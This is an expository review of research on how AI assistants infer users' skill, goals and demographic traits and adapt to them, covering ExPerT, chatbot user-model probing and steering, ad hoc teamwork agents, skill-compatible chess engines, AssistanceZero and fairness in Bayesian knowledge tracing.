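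ExPerT was much better at recognizing novices than at recognizing experts. Park and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.86 for novices and 0.43 for experts, although only 45 questions came from self-rated experts. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses members of a group or wrongly assigns others to it. Estimates were also less accurate when the ten examples came from other people, as they must for a new user.

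Hesitation can lower the skill estimate but smooth typing cannot raise it, so typing difficulties tend to make the method underestimate skill. A user's own examples offer some protection if they always type slowly, but less if they are unusually tired or have just changed keyboards. Park and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue, unfamiliar keyboards, different devices and motor impairments could mislead the method. Everyone in their study typed on the laboratory's computers, so it did not test the effect of changing devices.

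The students also rated two answers to each question, one ordinary and one adapted to the level they had stated rather than to ExPerT's estimate, without knowing which was which. Average satisfaction was 4.36 out of 5 for the adapted answers and 3.71 for the ordinary ones. In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated new answers to 522 of their old questions. Satisfaction averaged 3.59 without adaptation, 4.01 with the stated level and 3.98 with the estimated one. The estimate worked about as well as the stated level, though ExPerT needed ten self-ratings of level from each user to produce it.

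### Estimates that nobody programmed

ExPerT was designed to estimate skill, but chatbots also form estimates of their users without being trained to do so explicitly. A language model learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. People of different ages and levels of education tend to write differently, so a model that picks up on these traits predicts better. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses similar reasoning to test for hidden knowledge in a model. One test concerns the writer's native language, which may help a chatbot predict the next word even though developers probably never trained it to state what that language is.

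Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such estimates in LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot model whose internals researchers can inspect. The model represents a conversation as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a trait from the activations, on conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The probes identified the role-played user's trait 94% to 98% of the time on conversations they had not been trained on.

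Garg (2026) concludes in *How High Is 0.6?* that the probes' high accuracy alone does not show whether the model had formed its own estimate. Garg trained a classifier on short sequences from the text of the same conversations, without using the model's activations, and it was right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The role-played users had made their traits so obvious that the probes might only have been picking up what was already plain in the text.

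Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence by steering the model, which means altering its activations to shift its estimate of the user. They then compared its answers to 30 questions for each trait. Another language model correctly matched the answers to the versions of the user for 93% to 100% of the questions. When they set the estimate of the user's status to low, the chatbot stopped suggesting direct flights to Hawaii and wrote that there were none.

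Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes for steering because the probes that were best at detecting a trait were not the best at changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the same difference for truthfulness and sentiment in three other models. Accurately reading a model's estimate of a user's education therefore does not show how much that estimate influences the answers.

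Chen and colleagues also showed the estimates to 19 people as they chatted. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 people had at least a college degree, the highest of the three education categories, so the study could not test whether the system recognizes people with less schooling. Education is also a poor measure of skill in a particular field. The participants in ExPerT were all university students, yet they called themselves novices on half of their questions.

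*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) later examined what these estimates depend on, using 14,000 conversations written to control both what users said about themselves and whether they mentioned stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. All three models tested inferred users' traits from the stereotypes. In one conversation, a man who had stated his gender talked about clothing design, and the model inferred that he was a woman. Steering the models back towards what users had said about themselves largely corrected these errors.

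Probes that work on obvious cues can fail in ordinary conversation. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on messages in which users stated their traits. For one model, the probes had an F1 score of 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.43 on natural conversations. The paper's own method, trained on natural conversations, scored 0.70 on them. These scores measure agreement with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and those answers may be wrong.

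Holmov and colleagues could also change the model's estimates of a user's traits. Their method moved 78% of the model's answers to the intended value, but also changed 37% of the answers about other traits. Correcting a chatbot's estimate of someone's education could therefore change its estimate of their age or gender.

### Accuracy for different groups

Chen and colleagues' estimates, averaged over all turns, were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The comparison covers only eight men and eleven women, so it is weak evidence of a general difference. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used much more data, the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, then asked a language model to infer each person's age, gender and country.

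The model identified 89% of the men correctly but only 50% of the women. It correctly classified 69% of people aged 18 to 24 and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It identified the right country for 95% of the Indian users, compared with 53% of the Pakistani users, many of whom it classified as American or British. Its explanations often treated technical topics as a sign that the user was male, and technical skill as a sign that they were Western. For 212 of the Indian users, it inferred education with an average F1 score of 0.78.

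These errors concern demographic traits, and there is little comparable evidence for estimates of skill. Park and colleagues report errors by level of expertise, which does not show whether the method is equally accurate for women, older people or those writing in a second language. The associations that Zaman and Garimella found could affect estimates of skill too. If a model associates technical skill more with men and applies that association consistently, it will estimate less technical skill for a user it classifies as a woman than for a man who asks the same question.

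## Policies that adapt to the kind of partner

Estimating a user's skill is worthwhile only if the assistant then helps differently. With a type-conditioned policy, the assistant chooses its actions based on the estimated user type as well as the estimated goal. Much of the research on such policies belongs to ad hoc teamwork, the study of agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything beforehand. Peter Stone and colleagues set out this problem in 2010. Many experiments in the field use simulated partners because researchers can set the partners' skill exactly and run thousands of games.

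### A library of partner types

The classic approach starts with a list of the kinds of partner the agent might meet. For each type, the designer computes a best response in advance. When the agent meets someone new, it gives each type a starting probability and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as the partner acts. It then mixes the stored best responses according to those probabilities:

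π(*b* | *h*) = Σₖ P(*k* | *h*) × πₖ(*b* | *h*)

Here *h* is the history so far, *b* is an action the agent could take, πₖ is the best response to type *k*, and P(*k* | *h*) is the current probability of that type. The sum runs over every type in the library. A type can also combine a goal and a skill level, in which case P(*k* | *h*) is the joint posterior described earlier.

The mixture is easy to compute but is not always the best way to act under uncertainty. Suppose an assistant has seen *a*, *a*, *b* in the earlier two-goal example and thinks there is a 35% chance that the user is a novice. The best response to a novice is to show a tutorial, which is worth 2 points to a novice but −3 to an expert. The best response to an expert is to do nothing, which is worth 0 to everyone. The mixed policy shows the tutorial 35% of the time, for an average of about −0.4 points, so doing nothing would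 be better. Asking whether the user wants a tutorial would be better still, with an average of 0.5 points even if the question lowers every user's score by 0.2 points. But neither stored policy includes the question, because an assistant that already knows the user's type has no reason to ask.

*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to much larger problems than before. An earlier method, which relied on hand-built tables of how each team behaved, had handled at most 4,831 states and could take 12 hours to compute its best responses. RecBayes replaces the tables with neural networks. The agent first practises with each known team on each known task, learning a good policy for each combination by trial and error and recording what it sees. The researchers then train a recurrent neural network on these recordings to recognize the team and task. The network carries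 a memory from one step to the next, so its estimate can improve as evidence arrives. In use, it supplies the probabilities in the formula.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes in two grid games, one about gathering apples together and one about surrounding prey. The agent replaced one team member, saw only the squares around it, and received no record of its teammates' actions. Each team followed one of three strategies, such as heading for the nearest target, and the tasks differed in the side from which each member had to approach. The researchers scored the agent on a scale where 0 matches acting at random and 1 matches the teammate it replaced. One version of RecBayes scored at least 0.90 in 10 of the 12 settings, and the other did so in 11.

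This scale makes large delays look small because acting at random takes so long. In the larger hunting game with an unknown task, one version of RecBayes took 79 steps on average and scored 0.85. The original teammate took 12 steps, and an agent trained the same way but given the task beforehand took 18, so most of the delay came from having to work out the task.

### Partners missing from the library

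Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes only with teams it had trained with, and they leave unknown teammates to other methods. This is a serious gap for a public assistant, because no designer can list every kind of user. The probabilities of the listed types always add up to 100%, so one of them ends up with a high probability even if none fits the user.

Suppose the library contains only the expert and the novice from the two-goal example, who pick the fitting action 95% and 65% of the time. The actual user picks it 80% of the time, halfway between the two. The assistant starts undecided and watches the user take 50 actions, 40 of them fitting, on a task whose goal it knows. It then puts the probability that the user is a novice at 99%, and more evidence of the same kind would make it more certain. But a novice who matched the library's description would pick at least 40 fitting actions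 less than 2% of the time. An assistant could notice the problem if it checked how well its favoured type predicts the user's actions, as well as whether it predicts them better than the other types do.

The assistant can notice it and still not provide the right help. The user might be an experienced person with a hand tremor, who needs larger buttons. The mixed policy can take only actions that at least one of its best responses would take, so it cannot offer larger buttons if neither stored policy ever enlarges a button. Ribeiro and colleagues mention two methods for unfamiliar teams. One weighs the features that a new team shares with known ones, and the other keeps updating a model of the world as the agent works with the team.

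### Adapting through memory

A designer can also train one recurrent policy with many different partners instead of building a library. The policy's input does not include a label for the kind of partner it has. If adapting to the partner earns more reward, the network may learn to track the partner's skill in its memory.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied when this happens, using the soup-making game Overcooked with the work divided into preparing ingredients and serving. Their simulated partners had to wait different numbers of steps between actions on each job, so a partner could be quick at one and slow at the other. The agent had an extra action that set its partner's job, and it was trained only on the reward for making soup.

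The agent made more soup with new partners than either an agent without memory or a recurrent agent trained with a single partner. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at. To see what its memory held, the researchers trained probes to predict the partner's speed from the network's internal state. The probes did no better than chance at the start of a game but improved as the agent saw more of its partner.

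The probes did much worse on an agent that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not choose their jobs. They recovered even less about partners' speeds from its memory than from that of the agent trained with one partner. Variety in training was therefore not enough, and the agent learned to track its partner's abilities when it could use that information to divide the work. This suggests that a spreadsheet assistant may never learn to recognize beginners if it can only complete the next command, and is more likely to if it can also choose between a hint and a finished result.

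The agent could also adjust during a game. Midway through some games, the researchers replaced a partner who was fast at preparing and slow at serving with one who had the opposite strengths. Production dropped and then recovered as the agent reassigned the jobs. In another experiment, an agent that could not see its partner made 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. This result is weaker evidence that the agent modelled its partner, because a policy that copes well with all partners without modelling them could also score highly. All the partners were simulated, and in the main experiments they differed only in speed, whereas real beginners also misunderstand the task.

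Training with varied partners can also fail by producing one compromise behaviour for everybody. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, try to prevent this by splitting the agent in two. A recurrent manager observes the partner and chooses one of several modes of behaviour, and a lower-level policy carries it out. During training, the lower-level policy receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus that grows as its actions in the current mode differ from its average actions across all modes. The bonus keeps the modes distinct, so the manager's choice changes how the agent behaves. In Overcooked, the agent outperformed strong alternatives with unfamiliar simulated partners and with people.

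### Estimating what a partner can do

The methods described so far learn about a partner within one task or a fixed set of tasks. A household robot would do better to carry what it learns from one chore to the next. If a person leaves a bulky box for the robot to carry, the robot needs to infer whether the person cannot lift it or just chose another job, because an inability will also affect later chores.

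*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a partner by a list of capabilities, each marked 1 if the partner has it and 0 if not. An action that requires a missing capability has no effect. Ten capabilities allow 1,024 different partners and twenty allow more than a million, but the agent doesn't need a stored policy for each one. It does need to know the goal of every task, unlike a goal-inferring assistant.

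After each task, the agent guesses 500 capability lists at random. For each guess, a planner works out how the pair would have done the task if that list were correct. The agent compares this simulated run with what actually happened and keeps the guess if the two are similar enough. The share of kept guesses that include a capability becomes the probability that the partner has it. The agent then assumes the partner has every capability whose probability is above 50% and plans the next task accordingly.

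This worked well in a simulated flat, where a robot and a simulated person tidied up together. After five tasks, the robot had correctly identified nearly all of the person's twenty possible capabilities, such as being able to pick things up in the kitchen. The person had to correct about 75% of the robot's actions at first. This fell below 5% for a person who could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, and below 30% for a more capable person.

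In Overcooked, the agent misjudged about two of ten capabilities after five tasks with simulated partners. It gave them fewer jobs they couldn't do, but two of the three kinds of partner still corrected it about as often as before. An agent can know what its partners are able to do without knowing which of several equally good plans they will follow.

Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing 15 games each with a fixed assistant. The researchers assigned the limitations. In some games players could not handle vegetables, in others they could not chop or deliver, and in the rest they could not handle plates or deliver. The screen listed these limitations and showed the assistant's next action, which the player could overrule. The researchers ran their estimation method on the recordings afterwards, so no participant received help adapted to their capabilities.

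The original method failed on these recordings. It got 49%, 75% and 46% of the capabilities wrong for the three kinds of restriction, while random guessing would get 50% wrong on average. It failed because it compared each person with a single plan. A person with exactly the capabilities the agent guessed may still fetch the plate before chopping the lettuce, or take a detour. The planner's version of the game then differs too much from the real one, and the agent rejects a correct guess. The agent usually kept fewer than 10 guesses per task, and often too few to update its estimate at all.

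A revised version generates up to 50 different plans for each guess and keeps the guess if any of them resembles what the person did. This reduced the errors to 29%, 39% and 27%, which is a large improvement over the original method but still a poor result. For players who could not handle vegetables and for those who could not handle plates or deliver, the revised method was barely better than assuming that every player could do everything, which would be wrong about only three of the ten capabilities, or 30%.

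Real users may also be harder to describe than these participants, who had clear restrictions and could read them on the screen. A list of ones and zeros cannot represent someone who can click a small button but misses it one time in five. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest estimating preferences along with capabilities, which would bring back the ambiguity between what people want and what they can do.

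### Choosing the training partners

An agent that learns by practice can serve only the kinds of partner it has practiced for. The easiest practice partner to obtain is a copy of the agent itself, a method called self-play. Agents trained through self-play often work badly with anyone else, because they rely on arbitrary conventions, such as always passing on the left, and have never trained with a partner who makes many mistakes.

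Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found a simple way to add weaker partners. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three checkpoints of each: the untrained agent, which served as a beginner, the agent at half its final score, and the fully trained expert. Because the agents trained separately, they settled on different conventions. The researchers then trained a new agent as the best response to the whole collection. The partners did not learn during this stage, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

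To find out how much the checkpoints mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the finished experts. These are the average numbers of soups that each agent and its partner delivered per game in Overcooked:

| Test partner | Trained with checkpoints | Trained with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied, mostly skilled agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
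| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The agent trained only with experts was almost useless to a beginner. The agent that also practised with weak partners did better with both beginners and skilled partners, so there was no trade-off between the two in this test. Its result with untrained partners is partly due to familiarity, because its training collection contained others of the same kind. When Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play with the different agents, the agent trained with checkpoints scored higher than the alternatives, including one trained with an imitation of human players, and people preferred it.

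The mix of practice partners works much like a prior, because the agent maximizes its average result over all of them. A third of the partners here were untrained beginners, and removing half of those would make beginners count for less. One alternative is minimax training, which improves the result for the worst-served partner instead of the average.

An untrained network is also an odd stand-in for a human beginner, because it presses buttons at random, while a person new to the game already knows what soup is. Checkpoints differ in skill and convention, but they all trained for the same reward, so they don't represent partners with different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where onion soup is much quicker to make than tomato soup. A person who dislikes onions fetches only tomatoes, but an agent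 trained with checkpoints has practiced only with partners that make onion soup, and it ruins the person's tomato soup. The paper's solution is to add practice partners with a range of preferences, including inefficient ones.

Real people could supply some of the missing variety, but recording them is expensive. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) therefore uses a generative model to produce new practice partners. The model learns first from simulated players, and the researchers can then adjust it with a small amount of human play.

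### Chess engines with weaker teammates

Chess allows a more precise test of adaptation to skill, because players have ratings and programs exist at every level. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) asked whether a strong engine could learn to be a good teammate for a weak player. They used Leela, which plays better than any human, as the strong engine and Maia 1100 as the weak player. Maia 1100 is a program trained to imitate people rated 1100 on the website Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile of skill.

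In the main format, each team has a strong and a weak player, who may not consult each other. A coin toss before every move decides which of them plays it. The strong player must therefore avoid brilliant positions that its teammate would immediately spoil. In the other format, called hand and brain, the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player chooses a move for a piece of that type.

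Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of strong teammate. The tree agent looks ahead using Maia's predictions, so it considers the moves a weak player is likely to make. The expector agent simulates the next two moves for every possible result of the coin tosses and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. The attuned agent is a copy of Leela trained further on 10,000 games between mixed teams. Each agent played with a Maia teammate against a team of Leela and an identical Maia. The scores below are percentages, with a draw counted as half a win, so a score above 50 means the agent's team did better than Leela's. Maia 1900 is a version of Maia that imitates much stronger players.

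| | Tree | Expector | Attuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess against Leela, no teammates | 0.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| Built for Maia 1100, playing with Maia 1100 | 56.5 | 66.5 | 55.0 |
| Built for Maia 1100, playing with Maia 1900 | 41.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 |
| Built for Maia 1900, playing with Maia 1100 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Built for Maia 1900, playing with Maia 1900 | 50.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |

All three agents lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess, but all three beat it when both sides had a weak teammate. Playing weaker chess was not enough to win, since a team of two Maias scored only 7.5%. The adapted agents made somewhat worse moves than Leela. The expector's moves reduced its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's, but its teammate's moves reduced it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's teammate.

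Some of that difference came from the traps the agents set for the weak opponent, rather than from helping a teammate. A version of the expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its teammate scored 57.0%. The attuned agent showed no immediate helping effect. Most assistants have no opponent to trap, so 57.0% is a better indication than 66.5% of what adapting to a weak partner can achieve.

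An agent built for one level of skill did not always suit another. With Maia 1100, the expector built for Maia 1900 scored 55.0%, 11.5 points less than the one built for Maia 1100. With Maia 1900, the expector built for Maia 1100 scored 12.5 points less than the one built for Maia 1900. Agents built for the stronger teammate never did worse than Leela with the weaker one, in either format, but agents built for the weaker teammate fell below 50% with the stronger one in three of six cases. Hamade and colleagues suspect that these agents made poor moves to set traps, and that Maia 1900 did not fall for them. This explanation requires an opponent, so the same asymmetry may not appear in ordinary assistance.

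The kinds of mistakes a teammate made mattered as well as its skill. The researchers also weakened Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, until it played about as well as Maia 1100, though it made different kinds of mistakes. With this teammate, the expector and attuned agents built for Maia both scored 44%, worse than an engine that made no allowance for its teammate. An expector built for the weakened Stockfish scored 55%. So an assistant that correctly estimates how often a person makes mistakes may still help badly if it predicts the wrong kinds.

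People of similar skill may be more alike than these two programs. Hamade and colleagues took 23 programs, each trained to imitate one person, and paired each with an expector that used the general Maia model closest to that person's rating. The expector clearly beat Leela's team in 18 cases, and its median score across all 23 was 53.3%. A rating therefore provided part of the information the expector needed, but the advantage was much smaller than with the teammate it was built for. No human players took part in any of these tests.

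### AssistanceZero

Most of the systems above are given the goal and adapt to the partner. Laidlaw and colleagues worked on the opposite problem. Their assistant helps build a house in Minecraft without access to the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

A standard reinforcement learning method did badly at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best version built only about 7% of the house. The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding how to help. A recurrent network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant then uses these predictions to search possible sequences of actions, much as a chess program does. With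 a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. In a separate comparison, a version without memory contributed nothing useful.

The assistant learns with a simulated person, so its designers had to choose a model of human behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models. Two learned to build as well as possible, and one of these approximated noisy choice. Three imitated recordings of people, and the last three combined this imitation with planning ahead. Within each group of three, one learned from people building alone, one from people building with a human assistant, and one from both.

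| Human model | Log loss in predicting people's actions | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, noisy choice | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only, with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, alone | 2.11 | 30% |
| Imitation, with assistant | 2.13 | 40% |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation and planning, alone | 2.18 | 66% |
| Imitation and planning, with assistant | 2.25 | 74% |
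| Imitation and planning, both | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The log loss measures how well each model predicted people building alone, and lower is better. The models that only pursued reward built much faster than people and predicted them badly. Pure imitation predicted people well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Adding planning to imitation brought its speed close to that of people and made its predictions only slightly less accurate.

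The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. In most pairings, the assistant reduced the simulated person's work without leaving more of the house unfinished. Assistants trained with imitation and planning did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-only models did worst. This agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' warning against overestimating people's rationality, though the reward-only models also differed from people in style.

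The imitation models learned from recordings of five people building 18 houses. Four of the five had played Minecraft before. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a recurrent imitation model could represent a mixture of people with different skill, but one newcomer provides very little data on beginners. The model they chose, which combined planning with imitation of all 18 recordings, matches the average building speed, but this does not show that it covers the range from beginner to expert.

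For the final test, 16 people each built one house five times, starting with a practice round. They then built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with an assistant trained to imitate expert human assistants, in an order that varied between participants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitator. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others of the same kind.

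The researchers asked participants how much experience they had with Minecraft and other video games, and the appendix shows the answers, but neither the paper nor its appendices report any results by experience or skill. The study compared how many actions each person took with and without the assistant, so the data for such an analysis exist, although 16 people would be too few for a firm answer. The study also reduced the usual difference between beginners and experts, because everyone had practised on the same house and the game could display the finished house as a transparent outline, so participants did not have to plan the building themselves.

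## How a single model comes to favour the majority

Developers who train one assistant for everybody usually choose the policy with the best average result. Suppose a share *p*ₖ of users belongs to type *k*, and *J*ₖ(π) is the total reward the assistant can expect from policy π with a user of that type. The average is then

*J*(π) = Σₖ *p*ₖ × *J*ₖ(π)

Each type counts toward the average in proportion to its share of users. If 90% of users are experts and 10% are novices, a change that gains each expert one point raises the average even if each novice loses eight. An assistant that could identify each user's type could avoid the conflict by helping the two types differently. The shares matter when it has to treat both alike, because it cannot yet tell them apart or has only one way of helping.

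### The two-goal example with a mixed group

In the two-goal example with 90% experts, a user's first action raises the probability of the goal it fits to 92%. This is above the assistant's 90% threshold, so the assistant acts at once. It is right for 92% of users overall, but for 95% of experts and only 65% of novices, because experts and novices pick the fitting action at those rates. If the assistant had been told that the user was a novice, it would have waited for about eleven actions and been right 92% of the time.

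The assistant uses the true share of experts and the true error rates, and it applies Bayes' rule correctly, so when it assigns 92% to a goal, it is right 92% of the time across all users. But the first action reveals nothing about skill, so the assistant has to give everyone this average, which is slightly too low for experts and far too high for novices.

Maximizing the average can also produce the 90% threshold itself. Suppose the assistant must respond after the user's first action, either by helping with the likelier goal or by asking which goal the user has. The right help scores 1 point and the wrong help 0. Asking always leads to the right help but loses 0.1 points for the interruption, so it scores 0.9 with everyone. Helping at once scores an average of 0.95 with experts and 0.65 with novices. Compared with asking, it raises each expert's score by 0.05 and lowers each novice's by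 0.25, but there are nine experts for every novice, so it has the higher overall average. Asking becomes better only when more than one user in six is a novice.

If the shares are reversed and 90% of users are novices, one action raises the probability of a goal to only 68%. Three matching actions in a row raise it to 89.6%, just below the threshold, and a fourth raises it to 94.7%. If the user's actions are mixed, the assistant waits until one goal leads by four actions.

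| | 90% of users are experts | 90% of users are novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average actions before help, expert | 1 | 4.4 |
| Average actions before help, novice | 1 | 11.3 |
| Right goal, expert | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Right goal, novice | 65% | 92% |

Experts in the minority wait more than four times as long for help as they would among other experts, though the help is almost always right. Novices in the minority get help immediately, but it is wrong more than a third of the time.

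The majority has even more influence when the assistant has a single setting for everyone. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) discusses a case in which one group's ideal setting is −1 and the other's is 1. These could stand for brief and detailed explanations. If 90% of users want −1 and the loss is the square of the distance from a user's ideal, the setting with the lowest average loss is −0.8. Each majority user then has a loss of 0.04, and each minority user 3.24. If the loss is the plain distance, the setting with the lowest average loss is −1, even if the majority is only 51%.

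### Knowledge tracing

The assistant in the two-goal example had an accurate model of each type of user. Many real systems instead use a pooled model, which developers fit to data from all users without distinguishing types. Tutoring programs provide some of the best evidence on the effects of pooling. The student's goal, learning a skill, is given in advance, so the program's errors concern only what the student can do.

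Many of these programs use Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not, and describes each skill with four probabilities:

- P(*L*₀), that the student knows the skill at the start
- P(*T*), that a student who doesn't know it learns it from one exercise
- P(*G*), that a student who doesn't know it guesses the right answer
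- P(*S*), that a student who knows it slips and answers wrongly

The program keeps a running estimate, P(*L*), of the probability that the student knows the skill. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

P(knows | correct) = P(*L*) × (1 − P(*S*)) / [P(*L*) × (1 − P(*S*)) + (1 − P(*L*)) × P(*G*)]

A wrong answer works the same way, with P(*S*) in place of 1 − P(*S*) and 1 − P(*G*) in place of P(*G*). The program then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

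new P(*L*) = P(knows | answer) + (1 − P(knows | answer)) × P(*T*)

When the estimate passes a threshold, usually 95%, the program treats the skill as mastered and moves the student on.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated two types of student who differed only in their chance of learning the skill from each exercise, which was 5% for slow learners and 30% for fast learners. They fitted a single model to 200 students, drawn from both types with equal probability, which gave a learning rate of 9.6%. If a student answers the first four exercises correctly, the model gives a 97% probability that they know the skill, and the student moves on. The true probability is 99% for a fast learner but only 84% for a slow learner.

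Doroudi and Brunskill then taught 5,000 simulated students of each type with several methods. In the table below, extra exercises are those a student did after learning the skill.

| Method | Slow learners passed without learning | Fast learners passed without learning | Extra exercises, slow | Extra exercises, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Correct model for each type | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
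| Three correct answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five correct answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

The two types were equally common, so the gap came from pooling, not from a majority outweighing a minority. It is fairly small, since about 5% of students are expected to move on too early under a 95% threshold. The pooled model was much fairer than giving everyone the same number of exercises, which would have required about 46 extra exercises per student to get the gap as small. But Doroudi and Brunskill point out that small gaps can accumulate when each lesson builds on the last.

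Corbett and Anderson had noticed the same pattern in their original work with real students. Their model underestimated above-average students, who did more exercises than they needed, and overestimated below-average students, who did too few. Adjusting the four probabilities to each student's error rate improved the predictions. But in later experiments, weaker students scored lower on the final test, although the model predicted that nearly everyone had mastered the material.

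One explanation, from Doroudi and Brunskill, is that the model can be wrong about how people learn. They simulated students whose chance of a correct answer rose a little with every exercise instead of jumping when they learned the skill. A pooled knowledge-tracing model moved slow learners on when they had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly, and fast learners when they had a 60% chance. Fitting a separate model to each type gave 45% and 56%, so the gap stayed at 11 points and both types did worse. To fit the gradual learning, the models had set the chance that students who know a skill still answer wrongly at more than 40%, so they counted students as having mastered skills that they often got wrong.

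One program correctly assumed that students learned gradually, and estimated each student's ability and learning rate as they worked. It brought both fast and slow learners above 95%. The researchers also tried it on the original students, who learned all at once. Nearly all of them learned the skill, but slow learners did 19.4 extra exercises on average, twice as many as fast learners did.

### Evidence from real students

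The simulated fast learners learned six times as quickly as the slow ones, but real students may differ much less. In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues reported that students using educational software vary greatly in what they know at the start but learn at very similar rates. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found strong support for this in another large and diverse sample, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*. However, estimates of how much learning rates vary depend heavily on which practice data the analysis includes. Even if rates are similar, a pooled model can misjudge students who differ in other ways, such as how much they already know or how well they read.

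Stinar, Lee and colleagues, in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, examined two years of records from 8,549 students using the mathematics program MATHia. Another program had estimated the students' reading ability from their first few interactions, and the researchers classified roughly the lowest quarter as weaker readers. In the first year, a pooled model predicted that weaker readers would answer correctly on their first attempt 70.8% of the time, and the actual figure was 68.7%. For the other students it predicted 75.2%, and the actual figure was 77.6%. The model therefore overestimated the weaker readers and underestimated everyone else, as Corbett and Anderson had found with weak and strong students. The errors were smaller in the second year, at 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points.

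The differences were much larger for some skills. For one exercise on exponents, the model's average prediction was 26 points lower for weaker readers. Weaker readers may really have done worse on that exercise, so the gap alone does not show an error. But the exercise could be testing reading as well as mathematics, and the model cannot separate the two. Stinar and colleagues suggest treating reading as a skill of its own.

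In the simulations, raising the mastery threshold for everyone from three correct answers to five helped protect weaker students. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) tested six models and 12 thresholds on records from four real teaching platforms. Stricter thresholds did not reliably narrow the gap in how well students with strong and weak records performed after moving on. Where the gap did narrow, it was sometimes because few weaker students had passed at all. In the most unequal case, students with the strongest records passed 3.26 times as often as those with the weakest. Some of this difference is justified, since stronger students know more. The study used existing records, so it could not show how students would have learned under a different threshold.

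### Learning the student's type

A tutoring program can do better by inferring what kind of learner it is teaching. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, gave a program the correct models of Doroudi and Brunskill's slow and fast learners. The program initially treated the two types as equally likely, then inferred each student's type together with what they knew, much as an assistant can infer skill together with a goal. It assumed that a student learns every skill at the same rate, so what it inferred from one skill helped it teach the next.

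These are the shares of skills that 200 simulated learners of each type had learned when the program stopped teaching:

| Number of skills | Pooled model, slow | Pooled model, fast | Inferred type, slow | Inferred type, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 100% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| 20 | 94.5% | 99.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |

Inferring each student's type made no real difference with one skill, because the program had too little evidence, but with 20 skills the gap disappeared. Fast learners benefited mostly by saving time. They did 120 exercises on average instead of 170, while slow learners did 493 instead of 467. A program that knew each student's type from the start produced almost the same numbers.

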